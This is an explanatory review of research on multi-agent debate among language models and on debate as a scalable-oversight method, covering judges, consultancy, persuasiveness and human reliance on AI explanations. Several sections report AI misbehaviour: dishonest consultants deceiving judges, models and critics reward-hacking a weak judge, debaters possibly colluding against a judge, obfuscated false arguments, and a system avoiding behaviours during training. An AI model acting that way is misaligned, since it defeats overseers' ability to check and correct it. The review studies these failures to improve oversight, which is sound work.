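The vote gains eight points over a single copy without any copy reading another's answer. With 25 copies, the vote is right about 85% of the time. But when each copy has only a 40% chance of being right, a vote among five copies is right just 32% of the time. With more than two options, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the answer each copy is most likely to give.

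In an experiment that compares five debating copies with a single copy, the measured effect of debate therefore includes the effect of the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) set out to measure the two effects separately in *Debate or Vote*.

### A model in which discussion adds nothing

Choi and colleagues represent each copy by positive numbers $\alpha_k$, one for each option $k$. To answer, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as its parameters, then draws an option using those probabilities. Averaged over the possible sets of probabilities, it chooses option $k$ with probability $\alpha_k / S$, where $S$ is the sum of the copy's numbers. After each round, the copy adds 1 to $\alpha_k$ for each reply that chose $k$, including its own.

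Let option 1 be correct, so that a copy's belief in the correct answer is $p = \alpha_1 / S$. If it reads $n$ replies from copies with the same belief, it can expect $np$ of them to be correct. Its expected belief after the round is

$$\frac{\alpha_1 + np}{S + n} = \frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the correct option and 2 on the wrong one, each has a belief of 0.6 in the correct option. Every copy's belief rises to 0.7 if four of them answer correctly and falls to 0.5 if only two do. The average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6, so the belief is a martingale.

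The theorem is about the belief of a single copy, so it doesn't show how discussion affects the final vote. In this example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 66.7% of the time after one exchange, averaged over the exchange's possible outcomes. The exchange gives all five copies the same new belief, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them.

The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This condition holds if the copies start out identical and all read one another. Choi and colleagues show that it can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours in a line or ring.

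A more contestable assumption is that copies count answers and ignore reasons. Under this assumption, a careful proof changes a copy's belief exactly as much as a guess does. People who expect debate to work expect good arguments to persuade more often than bad ones, but the theorem rules this out by assumption. It is still useful for showing that discussion among identical copies raises the average belief in the correct answer only if correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

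Choi and colleagues also report that the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over five rounds, but their figures seem to start after the first exchange. On arithmetic, copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B start at 54%, while single copies scored 81% in the main experiment. If the first exchange caused that drop, discussion made the answers less accurate, which the paper's theoretical model does not predict. On formal logic, accuracy fell from 49% to 40% between the first and fifth rounds.

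### Five copies with and without a debate

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer questions from seven tests, including GSM8K and tests of arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
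| Vote, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |

On average, the vote beat debate with both models, even though the debates used several times as many calls. But according to a recount in *PACE* (2026), the two-round debate beat the vote in 6 of the 14 combinations of model and test, tied in 1 and lost in 7. The debate scored 3.1 points lower on average, or 1.6 points lower without Qwen's arithmetic test, where the vote got 99% and the debate 76%. With three copies of GPT-4, the vote and a one-round debate scored within a point of each other on each of four tests.

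Part of the disagreement with the 2023 results may come from how a program extracts the final answer from a reply. When Choi and colleagues told each copy to state its answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they used Du and colleagues' earlier extraction method, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. A second round may give a copy another chance to write its answer in a form the program can read, and the resulting higher score would look like better reasoning.

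Choi and colleagues froze a copy's answer as soon as it was right, to find out how much debate could gain by protecting correct answers. On formal logic, Qwen's five-round score rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires the answer key, and it inflates debate's score because a copy needs to be right in only one of several rounds. Two versions that don't need the key, which steer copies towards the previous round's majority, averaged up to 76.3% over the seven tests. This was much better than ordinary debate but still no better than voting once without debate.

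Voting is harder to use on free text, so debate has fewer alternatives there. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT write biographies of computer scientists, and debate raised the share of facts it got right from 66.0% to 73.8%. They observed that copies tended to drop facts they disagreed on. Choi and colleagues found almost no change over three rounds when Qwen summarised news articles, but they used only 30 articles and scored the summaries by word overlap.

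### Comparisons at similar cost

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared several kinds of debate with cheaper methods, using GPT-3.5 and seven datasets. They plotted accuracy against cost in dollars but did not give the methods equal budgets. No method was best on every dataset, and debate did not reliably beat self-consistency. At its best settings, the debate method of Du and colleagues scored 64% against self-consistency's 60% on one set of medical questions, but 73% against 78% on another.

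Smit and colleagues also tested 50 of the counter-intuitive arithmetic questions, each with two answers to choose from. Self-consistency got 56% right and the debate with compulsory disagreement got 52%. Guessing would get 50% on average, and the sample is small, so this test neither confirms nor refutes the original gain.

Later experiments matched the amount of computation more closely. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to compare a three-round debate among three copies with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single copy by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote. Almost all of the improvement came from the first exchange. Debate also takes more computation than a vote with the same number of replies, because the copies have to reread a growing transcript.

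A model may not need other copies to revise its answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions when they revised their answers alone and 60.7% when they debated. Revising alone also used about a third as many tokens. Two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

Some evidence favors debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points with comparable compute, and that debate was more efficient with more copies than rounds. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. The result depends partly on which method debate is compared with. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), self-consistency does at least as well as debate, but debate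 beats a single copy that generates the same number of tokens in one long chain of thought.

Debate between identical copies seems roughly as accurate as a vote, and it usually takes more compute. Many published designs have had little testing against alternatives. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that the field settled on its standard set-up by convention rather than by systematic comparison.

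### Copies that give up correct answers

If four of five copies are right and the fifth switches to their answer, agreement increases but the vote's result stays the same. Discussion beats a vote only if it overturns wrong majorities or settles ties more often than it spoils correct majorities.

Copies do seem to respond to whether the majority is right. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), which tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, copies in a wrong minority adopted a correct majority's answer 65.2% of the time, while copies in a correct minority adopted a wrong majority's answer 43.3% of the time. The gap suggests that copies respond to more than how many others hold each answer, contrary to the assumption behind the martingale. But 43.3% is still high, and these are the copies whose arguments could have corrected the group. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise found, on logic puzzles,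 that success depended on overturning a wrong consensus. Copies that started in a correct majority hardly ever ended up wrong.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had models of different ability debate and found that accuracy could fall even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading the others' reasoning.

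A copy that changes its answer during debate may be conforming to the others, or it may have changed its mind simply because it was asked to reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these causes by testing GPT-4o with three versions of the second round, in which a copy reconsiders alone, sees the others' answers, or sees both their answers and their reasons. When at least one other copy was correct, helpful changes towards another copy's answer outnumbered harmful ones. This supports the idea that copies can get useful information from each other, though more helpful changes by individual copies don't necessarily make the group's decision correct more often.

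Agreement can also be superficial. The experiments in *Silent Dissent* (2026) used statements that a model can complete only by using an unstated intermediate fact. When copies switched to the majority's answer, their internal activity still represented the fact behind their original answer. This held in all four models tested, even when the earlier answer was hidden. The result is a reason not to treat a unanimous final round as several independent endorsements. It does not show that the copies still held their original opinion, because a network can represent a fact without relying on it.

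### Mixed models and forced disagreement

Different models may make different mistakes, so a mixed group is more likely to include one that argues for the correct answer. On 20 GSM8K problems, Du and colleagues found that Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that existing debate methods generally failed to beat a single chain of thought, but it also recommends mixing models. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, the largest gain over self-consistency, 2.7 points, came from a system that combines the answers of several different models without a debate. However, mixing also exposes good models to bad arguments, as the results of Wynn and colleagues show.

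Giving copies of one model different roles is an easier way to vary their answers. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other professionals. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. With similar roles on GSM8K, debate scored only 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for voting.

Whether forced disagreement helps depends even more on the question. Smit and colleagues added an instruction to agree with the other debater a given percentage of the time. In the debate method that otherwise required disagreement, setting this percentage high improved accuracy on medical questions by about 15% and moved the method from worst to best. On the counter-intuitive arithmetic, a low percentage worked better. An opponent who must object will mostly argue for wrong answers when the first answer is usually right, but on a trick question the objection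 is often correct.

Liang and colleagues found that moderate disagreement worked better than telling debaters to disagree on every point. Their judge chose the objecting side more often, by 104 to 87 when all three roles used GPT-3.5 and by 124 to 67 with GPT-4. Favoring the objector helps only where first answers tend to be wrong. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which covers a wider range of tasks, cooperative debate beat a single copy on most datasets, but an adversarial version with a weaker model sometimes did worse than a single copy.

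## Debate with assigned answers and a judge

Multi-agent debate can end up with no agent arguing for the right answer. Assigned-answer debate gives each option its own debater, and a judge picks the answer. Researchers developed the method to study scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of AI systems that may know more than they do. The experiments test whether a judge who knows less than the debaters can still tell which of them is right.

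### A story the judge cannot read

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Researchers choose science-fiction stories and questions that readers tend to get wrong after skimming, and keep two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran each debate as follows.

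1. Two copies of a model read the story and the question. The prompt tells one copy to defend option A and the other to defend option B. The judge receives the question and both options, but not the story.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument of up to 150 words at the same time, so neither can react to the other's wording. They may quote the story. A program compares each quotation with the text and marks exact matches as verified.
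3. In two further rounds, each debater reads the arguments so far and writes another.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an option. The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotations.

The comparison condition is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one option and the judge can ask questions. The adviser defends the correct option half of the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training a model on human approval. If people cannot tell true answers from false ones, such training rewards a model for sounding right.

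### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*. Michael and colleagues say it mainly assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who makes a false claim faces an equally well-informed opponent who gains by exposing it. If debaters lose when their false claims are exposed, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training a model to win should make it more honest.

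This argument depends on the honest debater finding the flaw and explaining it in terms the judge can follow. The judge must then recognise a good refutation without being swayed by a bad one that is well presented. The debaters must also remain opponents, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

The original argument for debate is about debaters who have trained until neither can do better by changing strategy. In most of the experiments, the debaters are people or models that were only given instructions. These experiments can show whether arguing for the truth gives such debaters an advantage, but a dishonest strategy that nobody has discovered could still beat an honest debater.

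### Human debaters and human judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. After every round the judge gave a probability for each option, then chose whether to continue. If $p$ is the final probability on the correct option and $t$ is the number of times the judge continued, the judge's score was

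$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who continued twice and ended at 80% on the correct option would score about $-0.42$. Stopping at once with 50% on each option scores $-1$, and ending at 5% on the correct option scores below $-4$, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. No group judged the questions without help, but judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer before the arguments began, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

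The evidence for the difference is moderate. The experiment had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the ten-point gap was just large enough to be statistically significant. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy several months after the debates began, and the participants changed during that time.

The judges' mistakes help explain the gap between debate and consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. When judges of debates went wrong, the honest debater had often overlooked a useful passage (46% of mistakes), or the judge had stopped after a single round (25%).

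Human judges showed no such gap when GPT-4 was the debater or consultant. They were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted far less evidence than people did, often repeated quotations, and engaged less with its opponent's arguments. It was also worse at deceiving judges. Human consultants defending a wrong option deceived the judge 40% of the time, whereas judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong option. They were right only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a consultant who lies badly, but are left in doubt by one who is honest but unconvincing.

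### Model debaters that persuade better

Khan and colleagues got better debates from models by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and having another copy, which had not read the story, pick the most persuasive. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

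With two options, guessing would score 50%. The unaided human judges answered a separate set of 24 questions, so their 60% is only a rough baseline. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading all of it.

Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds. Their stated confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. In debates without questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

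### How to measure persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often a judge picked its option, a measure that requires no answer key. Because some options are easier to defend than others, the researchers had the debaters swap sides and averaged the results.

They then combined results against different opponents into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected share of wins for debater 1 is

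$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions per argument had a rating of 141, on a scale that set Claude 2.1 with a single version at 0. Under the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo would be expected to win about 69% of debates between them.

Each debater also received separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect options. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct option, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Argument Generation relies on a similar advantage for correct answers. In the debates, the judge had not read the story, so prior knowledge of the answer cannot explain much of the result.

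The advantage probably has several causes. The story usually contains better evidence for the correct option, and an opponent can quote a passage that contradicts a false claim. The models' training had also encouraged honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong option, until Khan and colleagues revised the prompts and chose wrong options that the story ruled out less clearly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the models' reluctance to lie, and a model without that reluctance might be harder to beat.

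### Why persuasive consultants do harm

Better debaters raised the judge's accuracy, while better consultants lowered it. Some simple arithmetic shows how both can happen. Let $c$ be the share of consultancies in which a consultant with the correct option convinces the judge, and $i$ the share in which a consultant with the incorrect option does. Each kind makes up half of the consultancies, so

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{c+i}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{c + (1-i)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c-i}{2}.$$

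In a hypothetical example, honest consultants convince the judge 90% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time, so the win rate is 65% and accuracy is 75%. If practice raises the honest consultants' rate to 95% and the dishonest consultants' rate to 60%, the win rate rises to 77.5% but accuracy falls to 67.5%. If consultants always convince the judge, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. They suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so selection could improve arguments for wrong answers more.

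In a debate between two copies of one model, exactly one side wins, so the correct side's win rate $c$ and the incorrect side's win rate $i$ sum to 1, and accuracy equals $c$. Greater skill therefore raises accuracy only if it helps the correct side more. It did in these debates, probably because a stronger honest debater is better at finding the passage that exposes a lie. In consultancy, nobody has a reason to show the judge that passage. Failure to extract such evidence contributed to 74% of human judges' wrong verdicts after consultancies.

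### Debaters also attack the rival answer

In assigned-answer debate, debaters support their own answer and also, as Khan and colleagues describe, argue that their opponent's claims are false. In a debate on the bread question, the debater defending the bread box would say that cold makes bread stale and that mould rarely matters within two days. The first point is a rationale for the bread box, and the second refutes the case for the refrigerator. The honest debater can therefore truthfully explain why the rival answer is wrong, while the other debater has to argue against a correct answer as well as for an incorrect one.

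The quality of these attacks can matter. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct debater had not responded adequately to the opponent. But when they varied the number of rounds, model judges did best after only one or two. GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell significantly in longer debates, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed about the same. Debaters can still attack in a single round, because each knows which option the opponent must defend, so the result suggests only that replying to the opponent's actual words added little for these judges.

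Khan and colleagues also ran debates with only arguments and debates with only quotations. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because they helped the debater on the wrong side more. Among the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

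Debaters in the reading experiments could use verified quotations, which a judge can trust even when the debater is dishonest. Without them, as Khan and colleagues note, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true. The experiments therefore show less about methods such as Think Twice Before Trusting, which have only the model's prose to compare.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

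Debaters can obviously help a judge when they have a text that the judge cannot read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when the debaters' only advantage is that they are more capable. They ran debates on nine tasks. Three had an article that the judge could not read, five had no hidden material and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of different ability judged.

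Debate beat consultancy overall on all three kinds of task. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, results were mixed when debate was compared with the judge answering alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
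|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues regard the middle two judges as the most informative, since Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. With those two judges, debate gave a small benefit or none. Debaters still had an advantage when they defended the correct option, but on these tasks the advantage was not clearly larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

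An analysis of 24 failures by the strongest judge suggests that the judge's own reasoning errors are one cause. In 11 of 12 failures on a logic task, the judge made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. On TruthfulQA, half of the 12 failures involved ambiguous questions that the debater on the supposedly wrong side could interpret in its own favour.

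*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which varied the capability of both debaters and judges on TruthfulQA, also found that more capable judges were better at picking the correct side. More capable debaters had no clear effect, which is unsurprising if both debaters improve together.

### Assigned sides and chosen sides

Assigning a consultant the wrong answer on half of the questions puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the model argues for wrong answers far more often than it would if it chose its own side. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time when sides are assigned. On the tasks with no hidden text, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct option 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with the model's choice would be right equally often.

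Kenton and colleagues therefore studied open consultancy, in which the model defends the option it prefers, and open debate, in which one debater does so and the opponent must defend the other option. They reused existing arguments for both. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned option matched the model's own direct answer. For open debate, they used the same comparison to identify which debater was defending the model's choice.

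In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly.

In an invented example of the trade-off, the model chooses the correct answer to 84 of 100 questions and an incorrect answer to the other 16. With only a consultant, the judge accepts 80 of the correct choices and rejects 3 of the incorrect ones, for 83 correct verdicts. In a debate, the judge accepts 72 of the correct choices and rejects 8 of the incorrect ones, for 80 correct verdicts. Debate produces three fewer correct verdicts, but the judge also accepts five fewer of the model's mistakes (8 instead of 13). Those accepted mistakes may matter more to someone who plans to train the model on the verdicts, because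 training would reinforce them.

Judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers that the model itself preferred than wrong answers assigned at random. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model's own mistakes fall on harder questions. An assigned wrong answer often belongs to an easy question, where a judge can tell that the argument is wrong. The comparison shows how the choice of questions affects the judge. It cannot show whether a model argues differently for an answer it has chosen, because every debater and consultant was assigned a side.

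### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on a real dispute, where people often have settled views. The judges either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and they assessed factual claims about it. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy in both groups, with the clearest benefits among those who accepted the consensus. In that group, people who began and ended with a wrong judgment became 20.0% more confident after consultancy and 9.9% more confident after debate. The sceptics' beliefs changed in similar ways under both procedures.

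Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each person judged only one case. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. People chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

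The rise is encouraging because it did not depend on hidden evidence. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it, so some of the improvement could have come from people changing their minds at random. The final difference of about nine points between the groups is a more cautious estimate of what debate added than the sixteen-point rise.

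Several people may judge better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate before deciding brought no further gain beyond reading it.

Model judges benefited less consistently. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly before reading the debates.

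Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false general belief about a topic before judging. Claude Sonnet 4 then fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may be weak evidence of how debate affects people's beliefs, because a model that keeps a false belief may just be following its instructions.

### A critic who may agree

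A judge may need only a good objection, not a full case for a rival answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

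The table shows how the critic changed the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to how well the judge identified correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
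| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first result shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. For example, a critic could point to an input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a clear gain requires a critic that is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and a judge that checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a clear gain, critic and judge recognised correct solutions about equally well, and the judges mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues caution that their conclusion does not apply directly to debates with assigned answers.

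Still, the experiment shows that debate can help even when the judge sees everything and no debater has to defend a false answer. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference, as in the earlier experiments.

### Training models to debate

A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a failure known as reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

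In the ordinary set-up, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight verdicts that accepted the answer. As training continued, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic. The critic's reward was $1 - r$, where $r$ was the solver's reward, so it rose when more verdicts rejected the solution. The critic did not have to defend a rival answer.

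With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = 45\%$$

of the difference. Keeping the accuracy matters more in practice than the two extra points. Someone who trains a model without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so would not know when to stop.

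The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but it prevents a critic from fully explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to usually produce this kind of exploitation unless something restrains the players. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

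The training results also qualify the finding that extra rounds do not help. When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver answer the critic made up for this. Prompted debaters may gain little from a reply because they were never trained to use one.

### Lies that nobody can pin down

Training also raises a theoretical problem that short debates about stories hardly test. The argument for debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater wins with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with any feasible amount of computation. For example, a debater might present a proof with thousands of steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which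 step fails, so the judge hears a detailed argument answered only by a vague denial.

The sketch sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. One requirement is a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments do not win. Another is assurance that the debaters try every rewarding strategy during training, because a system could avoid a behaviour to keep training from reinforcing it.

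In theoretical work, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It is designed so that an honest debater needs only modest computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. In 2025 they proposed prover-estimator debate, a recursive procedure meant to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments. The experiments above all used simpler exchanges, so prover-estimator debate still needs to be tested separately.

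## People who read arguments for one option or for several

A judge in a debate reads two sides that answer each other. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true usually reads a single explanation supporting whichever answer the model gave. A simple option between the two is to have the model write a case for each answer and show the reader both, without having the cases respond to each other. Whether this helps depends on the mistakes people make when they read only one case.

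### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In the following invented example, a person answers 100 two-option questions with advice from a model that answers 80 of them correctly.

| | Model right (80 questions) | Model wrong (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | 72 | 14 |
| Person rejects the advice | 8 | 6 |

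The over-reliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the under-reliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The person gets 72 + 6 = 78 questions right, two fewer than if they had accepted all of the model's answers.

Suppose a new way of presenting the advice cuts over-reliance to 50% but raises under-reliance to 20%. The person now gets only 64 + 10 = 74 questions right. If the model were right half the time, the same change would raise the score from 60 to 65. So we can't judge a fall in over-reliance without knowing how often the model is wrong.

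### Checking claims with one explanation or two

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers label claims as true or false. Each person checked 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that other people had written to be hard to verify. The workers were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. The third read an explanation in which GPT-3.5 gave its verdict based on those passages, and the fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth read two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, generated from separate prompts, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

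The single explanation had the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right on those claims and on the rest.

| What people saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

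People who read one explanation had almost the same overall accuracy as people who read the passages (74% and 73%), and they took about 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Reading arguments for both sides removed most of this harm, but also much of the benefit when the model was right, since readers no longer had a verdict to follow.

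If $q$ is the share of claims on which the model's verdict is right, the expected accuracies are

$$\text{one explanation: } 0.87q + 0.35(1-q), \qquad \text{both: } 0.73q + 0.56(1-q).$$

One explanation and two give equal accuracy at $q = 0.6$. At the actual 78%, one gives about 76% and two give about 69%, so on these figures the two-sided version loses more correct answers than it gains. It would compare better if the model were less reliable. Without the Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5's verdicts were right only 59.5% of the time, which is close to the break-even point. These estimates are rough, because each group made only about 70 judgments on the claims with wrong verdicts, and people who knew that a model was unreliable would probably trust it less.

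Readers of both explanations most often said that they had chosen the more convincing side (41.8% of their stated reasons). In another 26.9% of cases, the two explanations supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that a claim was true when asked to explain why it was false, and readers sensibly took this as a sign that there was no good case against the claim. They would lose this clue if the model followed instructions better and argued for the wrong side.

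Two of the claims show that whether readers can spot a wrong argument from the text alone depends on the kind of mistake it makes. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The case against it counted proposed missions as visits and argued that 14 moons contradict "more than 13". A careful reader can reject that without looking anything up. The other claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The case for it said he ranks third and the case against it said fifth, both citing Wikipedia. Fifth is correct, but readers couldn't tell that from the two texts, and some chose wrongly.

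### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes a larger experiment on single explanations that support wrong answers. In it, 205 people each saw 40 exam questions, each with an answer and an explanation from a model, and 30 of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

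People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. People who said they had relied on their own knowledge trusted correct answers more, with an average of 5.76 compared with 4.47 for wrong ones.

The near-tie somewhat overstates the problem, because someone who notices a mistake may well attribute the low rating to prior knowledge, and that case is then left out of the comparison. Over all the questions, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers. That gap is still small on a seven-point scale, but people did notice some of the errors. Fan and colleagues did not measure decisions, so the ratings don't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

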